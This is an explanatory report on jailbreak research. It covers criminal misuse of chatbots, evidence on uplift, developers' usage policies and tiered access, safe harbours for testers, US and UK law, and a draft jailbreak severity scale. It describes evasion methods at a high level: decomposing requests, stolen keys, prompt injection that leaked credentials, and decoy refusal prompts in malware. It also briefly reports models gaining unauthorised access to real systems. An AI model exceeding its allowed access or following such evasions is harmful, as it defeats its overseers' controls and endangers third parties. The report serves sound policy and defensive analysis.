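Other evidence suggests that jailbreaking is common among criminals. Cisco's Talos group studied AI chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were getting past safeguards easily, mostly on closed models. In February 2026, Google described underground services such as Xanthorox, which claim to run their own models but resell access to jailbroken commercial ones. Customers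 of these services don't need to know any jailbreaks themselves, so one working technique can serve many attackers. Neither account identifies research as the source of the techniques.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the year's most detailed developer report, covers December 2025 to August 2026. Many of the people it describes evaded safeguards without an elaborate jailbreak. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller, innocent-looking pieces. Some hackers used access keys stolen from paying customers, which hid their activity among the customers' own. A weapons group in Yemen hid the purpose of its requests, spread them over many sessions and got help with rocket guidance software. The group's test launch appears to have failed,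 and its members asked Claude for an explanation within hours.

Anthropic does not say where these people learned their methods of evasion, so it is again unknown whether the methods came from published research. The company picked the most notable cases, and Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic gave no figures for the scale of misuse. The report therefore shows what kinds of misuse happen but not how often.

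One case suggests that attackers read researchers' findings. A hacker linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters appeared to collect reports from bug bounty programmes while preparing attacks on particular companies. The hacker also claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of those companies. Bounty reports mostly concern ordinary software, so this doesn't prove that criminals read jailbreak papers, though those who read bounty reports probably do.

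Misuse of AI doesn't always involve a jailbreak. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* cites an Amazon finding that a Russian-speaking hacker used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries, and it doesn't mention a jailbreak in that case. Blaming jailbreak research for every AI-assisted crime would therefore overstate its harm.

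### What the model can add

The harm of a bypass depends on what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. The best public evidence for biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading language models (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless stand-in as the final product. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

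The models' safety classifiers were off, so participants had roughly the same access as someone who had bypassed them. Even a perfect jailbreak of the classifiers could hardly have given people of the same skill much more help.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the models made no significant difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video conveys manual skills better than text does. Over the weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them.

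The models may still have helped. Fewer participants finished than the researchers had expected, which was about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they got there about six days sooner. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 may therefore have hindered novices slightly or more than doubled their success, but a tenfold effect looks very unlikely.

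The trial also left out parts of a real attack. Participants had a working laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials secretly. They practised the steps separately, some in simplified form, and never had to combine them into one project. These omissions made the work easier than a real attempt. However, a trained biologist would have been better at asking the right questions and spotting wrong answers, so the results are weak evidence about experts. The researchers caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over the design.

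Anthropic reports that in its evaluations, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Participants in the trial had access to Opus 4. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it launched Fable 5 with much tighter restrictions on biology. Nobody has published a comparable trial with the newer models, so this change reflects Anthropic's lower confidence rather than measured uplift.

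Two cases from Anthropic's report illustrate the change. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with two of the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged their help mainly clerical. Another scientist used the much newer Opus 5 to produce a complete grant application for research on the smallpox family of viruses, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. Anthropic does not claim that either scientist meant harm, and much work separates a grant application from a virus, but this sort of planning used to require an expert.

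In cybersecurity, a model can do much of the remaining work itself, because the crime takes place on computers. In one theft that Anthropic describes, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 showed that a jailbroken model can also keep almost all of its hacking ability. A cybersecurity jailbreak may therefore strengthen the last two links of the chain at once, whereas a novice with a biology jailbreak still has to do the laboratory work.

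### Harm from the testing itself

Testing can hurt people even if nobody misuses the results. Testers who check whether a model will describe torture, child abuse or methods of suicide have to read some of what it produces, perhaps for weeks. Content moderators who do similar work have reported lasting distress. Employers can reduce the exposure by having software screen outputs first, rotating staff and letting people refuse particular topics without explaining why.

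Some material is illegal as well as disturbing. In many countries it is a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, and wanting to test a safeguard may be no defence. Before it starts, a team needs either clear legal authority or a way to test that never produces the images.

Private data creates a different problem, because the people it belongs to never agreed to take part. When researchers extracted ChatGPT's training data in 2023, the output included real people's contact details. A count of the matches is often enough to show that such a leak exists, so testers can delete the text. An invented inbox usually works as well as a real one for testing agents that read email.

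A test can also harm third parties if it reaches beyond the system that its owner agreed to expose. Hidden instructions that a researcher plants on a public web page, for instance, may affect strangers' agents as well as the one being studied. Some AI evaluations in 2026 reached the systems of outside organisations, although their purpose was to test what models could do, not to find weaknesses.

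Criminals attack testing systems too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who fed malicious instructions to an AI company's automated evaluation system, which revealed its stored credentials, including working keys for several AI providers. The criminal tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days but failed to reach the intended target, an unreleased Claude model. A test system should therefore hold as few valuable credentials as possible, and a team's collection of working jailbreaks needs at least as much protection.

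### Whether attackers already know

Researchers who want to publish often argue that attackers already know most techniques, so secrecy mainly keeps defenders ignorant. A good deal of evidence supports this. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground forums and Telegram channels, and jailbreaking was one of the main topics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. The US Government Accountability Office, a watchdog that works for Congress, needed less than half a day to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to draw up detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). The plans may not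 have been workable, but the safeguards were clearly not hard to get past.

Attackers can also work some things out without any research. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (Markovic, 2026) describes hackers who put a fake request about nuclear weapons inside a malicious program, apparently so that AI tools would refuse to analyse it. Anyone could think of this trick after seeing a chatbot refuse a question.

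The argument that attackers already know a trick is weaker when it assumes that they all know the same things. Islamic State's contacts knew how to jailbreak chatbots in 2023, but Boko Haram's commanders did not, since trainers had to travel to their camps with laptops. A clear public guide could have replaced part of that training. An attacker who knows that a type of trick exists may also lack a version that works on a current model. A paper that includes the working text, or reports which model fails most often, saves that attacker trial and error.

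There is also evidence that some determined people cannot get past the strongest safeguards. The bird flu researcher used weak models because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Another group ran a service for virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable, and it sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Both had strong reasons to use a jailbreak for Anthropic's best-protected models if they had one. Anthropic also found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models in the period, apart from one case of illicit copying. However, it can report only the misuse it detects, and it might not detect someone with a good enough bypass.

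The argument that publishing a finding gives attackers little new holds best for simple, widely shared techniques against weakly defended models. It fails for an attack that took experts weeks, depended on inside access, or defeats a safeguard attackers haven't been able to beat. A research team that isn't sure which kind of attack it has found could ask a second team to look for the same weakness using only public information. If the second team succeeds in an afternoon, attackers probably can too. If it is still stuck after a month, publishing the details would give many attackers something new.

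Attackers may be able to act on a new technique faster than defenders, even when both learn of it on the same day. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah observe in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that exploiting an existing vulnerability usually takes less coordination than defending against it comprehensively. An attacker can try a new jailbreak within minutes, while a developer has to build a fix, check that it doesn't block legitimate users, and release it. The expectation that attackers would eventually find a technique is therefore a poor reason to publish it today, though the benefit to defenders may still be a good one.

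## Setting rules for users and protecting good-faith testers

Testers and criminals looking for jailbreaks type much the same things into a chatbot. Developers write their rules mainly to stop criminals, but testers have to accept the same rules to open an account. Testers should therefore know what a commercial model's developer forbids, who can grant an exception, and what could happen if they test without one.

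### What a usage policy does

A usage policy lists what a developer's customers may not do with its models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the account or take legal action. The policy also gives the company's staff definite rules to enforce. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a single team that writes the policy, tests models for harmful outputs and enforces the rules while people are using the product.

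Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn customers, slow down or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. A blocked request does not by itself count as a violation, which should reassure defenders whose ordinary work sets off the filters. But Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Staff probably did not look closely at most of those cases, so a tester could lose an account without anyone considering the purpose of the tests. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a gentler process, in which Google notifies violators, may restrict the accounts of repeat violators, and lets them appeal.

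Four developers' current rules treat testers quite differently: Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026; effective November 20), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok.

| Developer | What customers may not do | Who may do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intentionally bypass guardrails, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection | Anyone with Anthropic's prior authorisation |
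| OpenAI | Circumvent safeguards or do "unsolicited safety testing" | Specific partners that OpenAI approves case by case |
| Google | Get round safety filters, for example by manipulating the model into breaking policy | Possibly people with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reason, or whose work benefits the public more than it harms it |
| SpaceXSI | Jailbreak, use adversarial prompts or inject prompts | Members of an official red team and anyone with written consent |

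OpenAI's rule is the broadest, because it covers even tests that don't bypass any safeguards. Suppose a doctor asks ChatGPT a thousand plain questions about medicines to find out how often the answers are dangerous. The doctor hasn't bypassed a safeguard but may well have done unsolicited safety testing. In the same policy, OpenAI lets customers use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking", provided that they don't use the results to train competing models. The policy doesn't make clear where benchmarking ends and safety testing begins.

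As written, Google's exception is the most generous to researchers, since a scientific purpose may be enough. But Google says only that it "may make exceptions", and the policy gives no procedure for requesting one. A researcher who relies on it won't know whether Google agrees until after the tests. Written consent from Anthropic or SpaceXSI is harder to get but much safer to rely on.

Anthropic also has an exception for security research, which lets customers use Claude to test systems that they own, that the owner has authorised them to test, or that are within the scope of a bug bounty. The exception covers using Claude to attack other software, but not attacks on Claude itself. Anthropic separately forbids customers from using Claude to get round the guardrails of other companies' services, so a researcher who wants Claude to write jailbreaks for ChatGPT should ask both Anthropic and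 OpenAI first.

### Anthropic's four classes of cybersecurity use

Defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers, so a simple ban on hacking would work badly. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead trained its safety classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four classes.

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic tries to block all of them.
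- High-risk dual uses, such as turning a vulnerability into a working exploit, could do great harm, but security professionals do them every day. Anthropic blocks these on Fable 5 for now.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, are more often defensive. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, offer almost no opportunity for abuse. Anthropic blocks them only by mistake.

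The middle cases are difficult because a legitimate request and a malicious one could be identical, as could the answers. For example, someone might ask for an exploit that works against a hospital's patient records server. If the hospital hired this person to test its defences, the exploit will show the hospital what to repair, but otherwise it may be the first step in a theft. Anthropic says the cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier can't establish either from the text, since anybody can claim to have a contract. Anthropic therefore plans to block high-risk dual use until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

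A user's identity matters less when a request is clearly harmless or clearly dangerous. A stranger can safely get help with debugging, and Anthropic refuses to write ransomware even for a respected security firm. But the prohibitions also hinder defenders. Anthropic prohibits techniques for evading detection software because they are common in real attacks, while admitting that defenders regularly use some of them.

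A request's risk class can also change even if its wording stays the same. Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find it, and as high-risk otherwise. As competitors improve, more searches for vulnerabilities should become low-risk. A tester who relies on last year's list of permitted uses may therefore avoid work that is now permitted or do work that no longer is.

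### Access for vetted users

If a request is acceptable from some users but not others, a developer can check identities in advance and relax restrictions for those who pass, an approach called tiered access. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and reserved Mythos 5 for vetted users, who faced fewer restrictions. It also runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which let customers apply for adjusted safeguards in those fields.

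OpenAI has a more elaborate set of tiers for security work, which OpenAI's *Daybreak* help page sets out.

| Tier | Who can have it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing beyond ordinary access |
| Daybreak Blue | Vetted individuals, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on newer general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
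| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | Access to that model |

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. After approval, an administrator must enable Daybreak, and users must then switch it on for their requests. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit authorisation to test, and they may not share their access with their own customers. Under OpenAI's contract terms, if someone uses an organisation's credentials in breach of the terms, the organisation must cover third-party claims, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply.

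OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity checks won't prevent all misuse. The checks should deter people who fear being traced, but they are less effective against someone who steals a vetted user's credentials, as some of the hackers described earlier did with ordinary customers' keys. Such theft is more serious when the stolen account has greater privileges, which is one reason to limit GPT-6 Cyber to organisations whose security OpenAI has verified.

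Like Anthropic's exception for security research, Daybreak covers using a model to test other systems. Daybreak members must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, so a jailbreak researcher at a company with Daybreak Red needs separate permission to attack the model itself.

### What tiered access costs

Independent researchers lose the most under tiered access. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue but not Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. A freelancer with an excellent record therefore can't apply for reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, while an employee of an approved firm may get them with much less experience. OpenAI has a defensible reason, since an organisation can supervise its staff and pay for damage they cause. But the restriction means the most capable tools go mainly to people whose employers have commercial relationships with the developer.

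Personal connections may also help researchers get into OpenAI's research programmes. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression of this, and that applicants without such connections sometimes heard nothing. They based this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues in or before 2024, so it does not show how common the problem was or whether it continues under Daybreak.

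Identity checks can exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a researcher whose government would punish criticism of a state-backed system. They also make access depend on personal characteristics unrelated to skill, such as nationality. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mythos users lost access even though they had been carefully vetted.

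Developers also keep records of what people do with their models. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks and stop them. A company that deletes each session immediately would struggle to catch people who spread their requests over many sessions, as the weapons group in Yemen did. Retention creates difficulties for customers such as law firms and hospitals that may have promised not to keep any data, and Anthropic admitted that the change carried "real costs" for its business. Thirty days is not unusually long, since Google keeps prompts and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page.

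Data retention is a further difficulty for testers because the developer's logs contain their unpublished attacks and any private data the model revealed, and testers can't delete the developer's copy. Approval for Daybreak doesn't exempt testers from retention, as OpenAI arranges exemptions separately.

### How the rules put testers at risk

A tester who ignores the rules may be banned from a model, which can end unrelated projects too, because most researchers use the same few commercial models for all their work. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, part of its guidance for software developers, warns that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated violations. A student who tests a chatbot's safeguards through a university laboratory's account could therefore put the rest of the laboratory's research at risk.

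Companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, according to Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues. Their example comes from an article by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen, and Southen also co-wrote Longpre and Kapoor's proposal. Longpre and Kapoor's group also describes colleagues who avoided the most dangerous weaknesses, delayed their results or shared them only with friends, for fear of what a company might do. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) describe an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate flaws. These accounts are plausible, but nobody has measured how much research such fears prevented, which is hard to do because people rarely announce that they have abandoned a project.

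A company could also sue a tester for breach of contract. If it considers the access unauthorised, it might bring a claim under anti-hacking laws or complain to the police. The proposal cites lawsuits and legal threats against academics in computer security as precedents. Even a weak claim can frighten a student or hobbyist who would have to pay a lawyer to answer it.

### What a safe harbour should promise

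A safe harbour can remove much of this risk. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. A month later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors led by Shayne Longpre, set out a fuller scheme. In Longpre and Appel's summary, a company would publish rules of engagement for researchers and commit not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher had broken them.

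HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research on January 20. It has a commercial interest in more companies allowing testing, but its terms largely match what the academics asked for. These terms and a working example from ordinary software show what a good safe harbour needs to contain.

The document has to define good faith. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn primarily to improve security or safety. Someone who demands money to keep a flaw secret is not acting in good faith under this definition. The definition comes from computer security, where researchers look for ways to break into systems. A version for AI must also cover problems such as a model giving dangerous medical advice in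 response to an honest question. The 2024 proposal extended the definition to any unwanted behaviour that the company's usage policy normally disallows.

The rules of engagement specify which systems and methods are in scope. Adopting a safe harbour does not widen the scope of a HackerOne client's programme, so a model that the client left out stays out. HackerOne turns on its safe harbour for ordinary software by default in new programmes, but clients have to opt in to the AI version. A badge that covers only the ordinary version therefore does not mean that testers may jailbreak the company's chatbot.

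The central clause is the promise not to take legal action. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, promises participants in its bounty that it won't sue them, seek their prosecution or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations of the rules. Covering accidental violations is important because a promise that applied only to people who followed every rule wouldn't protect a tester who made an honest mistake. GitHub also grants a limited exemption from its other site policies. Without such an exemption, a company's other policies could forbid the testing that its bounty invites.

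A company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed a technical safe harbour as well, which would protect researchers from suspension. They suggested that companies either let trusted universities and nonprofits decide which researchers' accounts to authorise, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. HackerOne's explanation of its own terms is mainly about legal action, so a tester who relies on those terms should ask separately about bans.

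One company's safe harbour promise does not bind another company. If a tester has a shop's permission to attack its customer service chatbot, and the chatbot runs on a model from OpenAI, OpenAI's staff may see only a stream of jailbreak attempts from the shop's account. GitHub reduces a similar risk by sharing details of a report with an affected third party only after that party has agreed not to take legal action against the researcher. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission.

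HackerOne adds that the protection should apply from the start of the research, even if the researcher accepts the company's terms only when submitting a report. It also says the company should not be the only judge of whether the researcher acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. If the two sides can't agree, HackerOne tells them to consult best practice. But consulting best practice doesn't produce a ruling, and a company determined to go to court may still do so. An arbitrator agreed on by both sides would make the promise of protection much stronger.

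### The law in the United States

A company's promise does not bind prosecutors. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. CyberScoop describes HackerOne's AI safe harbour as an attempt to get companies to offer similar protection to people who study flaws in AI.

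The department's policy is useful but limited. It is not a law, so a later administration could withdraw it, and it does not stop a company from suing. Its definition covers testing of a "security flaw or vulnerability". Someone looking for a jailbreak that helps hackers can argue fairly well that this is security research, but the argument is weaker for someone testing whether a chatbot treats job applicants of different races equally.

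Copyright law also affects good-faith testers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which include computer programs. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considered a proposed exemption for research on generative AI, and the Librarian refused it.

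The refusal was less bad for researchers than it looked. According to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, one reason for the refusal was that many testing techniques don't circumvent access controls in the way Section 1201 forbids. Jailbreaking a chatbot through an ordinary account is therefore often outside this particular law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed this clarification, which the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had repeatedly asked for.

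The Office also found too little evidence that Section 1201 deterred researchers. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, attributed their difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms and suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports. The federal telecommunications agency disagreed and supported an exemption. Perlmutter's point still matters, because an exemption from copyright law would not reopen an account that a company had closed.

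The U.S. Copyright Office is considering a new round of Section 1201 exemptions. Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the existing exemption for good-faith security research. On October 28, 2026, the Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue until October 2030. Supporters of new or expanded exemptions have until December 7 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). A new exemption would not help anyone before late 2027.

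### The law in the United Kingdom

British testers have less protection. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorised access to computer programs a crime and contains no specific defence for good-faith research. It is unclear whether a court would treat a jailbreak as unauthorised access. The tester has permission to use the chatbot, but the developer could argue that this permission does not cover bypassing its safeguards. Breaking into the server behind the chatbot would be a much clearer offence, whatever the tester's motive.

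In February 2026, Dan Jarvis, a government minister, said in reply to a parliamentary question that a review of the Act was still going on, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The next day, opposition MPs debated a proposal to make the government review within a year whether a statutory defence was needed, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records. Later that year, the government announced in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, that it would update the Act through a National Security Bill.

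The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called the announcement a turning point, but said the test was whether the bill would contain a clear and workable defence. Computer Weekly quotes a supporter of reform who regards a public-interest defence as the minimum, because attackers already use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly. A defence written for security professionals might not cover someone who tests a chatbot for bias or harmful advice, so AI researchers should read the definitions closely when the bill appears. Until a defence is in force, a British tester's best protection is clear authorisation from the system's owner.

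### Why developers limit protection

Developers' most persuasive reason for limiting protection is that attackers can pose as researchers. The hacker linked to ShinyHunters, for example, claimed to have earned bounties from companies that were also targets. OpenAI similarly says it vets members of Daybreak because criminals could use the same tools for larger and more sophisticated attacks.

Developers also rely on being able to close accounts quickly. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so its defence depends partly on detecting successful attacks and shutting them down. If a researcher's account could not be suspended, anyone who stole its password would be protected too. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or other people.

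These are good reasons to limit technical safe harbours, but not to refuse legal ones. A promise not to sue people who acted in good faith would not protect a criminal, and the company can still block dangerous requests or suspend an account while it investigates. Letting universities vouch for researchers would reduce the number of impostors but leave out hobbyists. Hobbyists would benefit more from an appeal that staff had to answer within a few days.

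Some advocates doubt that companies will offer enough protection voluntarily. Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, wants system providers to be required to offer safe harbours. OpenAI still had a rule against unsolicited safety testing in November 2026, which supports the case for some outside pressure.

### What to settle before starting

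Longpre and Appel recommend that outside testers work from a checklist. A short one could contain the following steps.

- Get permission in writing from the owner of the system, or save a dated copy of the bounty rules and safe harbour that grant it. Then check whether anyone else's rules apply, such as those of the company that supplies the model or the maker of an AI tool that will generate the attacks. Read any confidentiality terms before accepting them. For an open-weight model, check whether the licence restricts any uses.

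- Write down the scope, including the model versions, accounts, methods, dates and maximum number of attempts. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they engage in it. Keep the answer, because the person who gave it may have left the company by the time of a dispute.

- Isolate the test from real people and systems, with invented data, worthless credentials and only the internet access it needs. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, so an instruction to the model to stay inside the test is not enough. Use a separate account from colleagues who depend on the same provider, if the provider allows it.

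- Decide what to do with private data before any appears. The team should know which details it needs to keep as evidence, who may see them and when it will delete them. It should also find out how long the provider keeps its own copy.

- Take legal advice about illegal material, and exclude any test that could produce sexual images of children unless the team has clear legal authority. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all report such material to the authorities, and none of their policies has an exception for researchers. Agree in advance whom to contact if a model produces it unexpectedly.

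- Agree when to stop and who can order it. Testers should stop once they have enough evidence to demonstrate the flaw, and immediately if they reach a stranger's data or a system outside the agreed scope. If the provider suspends the account, they should appeal and wait. Opening another account to continue breaks Anthropic's rules in its own right, and it would make a claim of good faith much harder to believe.

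## Grading how serious a weakness is

After testers demonstrate a weakness, someone has to decide how serious it is and how quickly to act. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks. They disagreed about how serious one was, and Claude Fable 5 went offline for almost three weeks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 is less restricted and is meant for vetted users. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have given any customer something close to Mythos 5.

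The Amazon researchers who got round some of those safeguards had Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, officials heard within days of the launch that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department imposed export controls. The US government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

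Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't tell in real time which customers were the foreign nationals that the order covered. The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, and the government had supplied only verbal evidence.

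Officials had some reason for caution. A source they trusted had reported a way to bypass the restrictions on a model whose unrestricted version was exceptionally good at hacking, and officials could not yet know how far the technique extended. But the source's credibility showed only that the bypass was probably real. To judge the danger, officials also needed to know what an attacker could do with the bypass that other tools didn't already allow.

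Anthropic tested this by giving the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

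These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report added little to what attackers already had, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have extracted something more dangerous when applied to other software. Anthropic's announcement does not describe how widely the company tried the technique. The exploit code also complicates the company's account, because under its published rules, exploit development is high-risk and Fable 5 should block it. A short demonstration may be far from a usable weapon, but in June the developer and the government had no shared way of judging whether it was.

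Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. This argument serves the company's interests, but it is sound, because by the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined.

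CNAS criticised the process too, because the model went offline before the jailbreak's severity was settled. It wants two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported attack and its variants, try them on other companies' models, and assess the risk before the government chooses a response. That response could range from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access. An order based on nationality also fit the problem poorly, because American criminals can use the same jailbreak.

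The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier. According to Anthropic, the government testers who had examined the old and new safeguards considered both "extraordinarily strong". Lifting the controls doesn't show which side was right about the original jailbreak, because Anthropic had blocked it by then.

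The repair made Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests from ordinary users, which it now passes to Opus 4.8. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a similar experience when asking Fable 5 to find recent literature on jailbreaks, although it isn't clear that the new classifier was responsible. Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so blocking this technique on Fable 5 probably took very little away from attackers.

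### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes.

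| Axis | What graders estimate | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
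| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different kinds of skill. Suppose a jailbreak takes an expert in language models a week to get working, but the model then writes attacks that impress professional hackers. The jailbreak scores high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation. If most of the model's output were useless and only a professional hacker could pick out the good parts, the capability gain would also be lower, because the attacker would still need expert judgement.

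If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, graders add up the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level. They may then use their judgement to raise the level, but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software; nobody can fix the weakness soon; or the weakness becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

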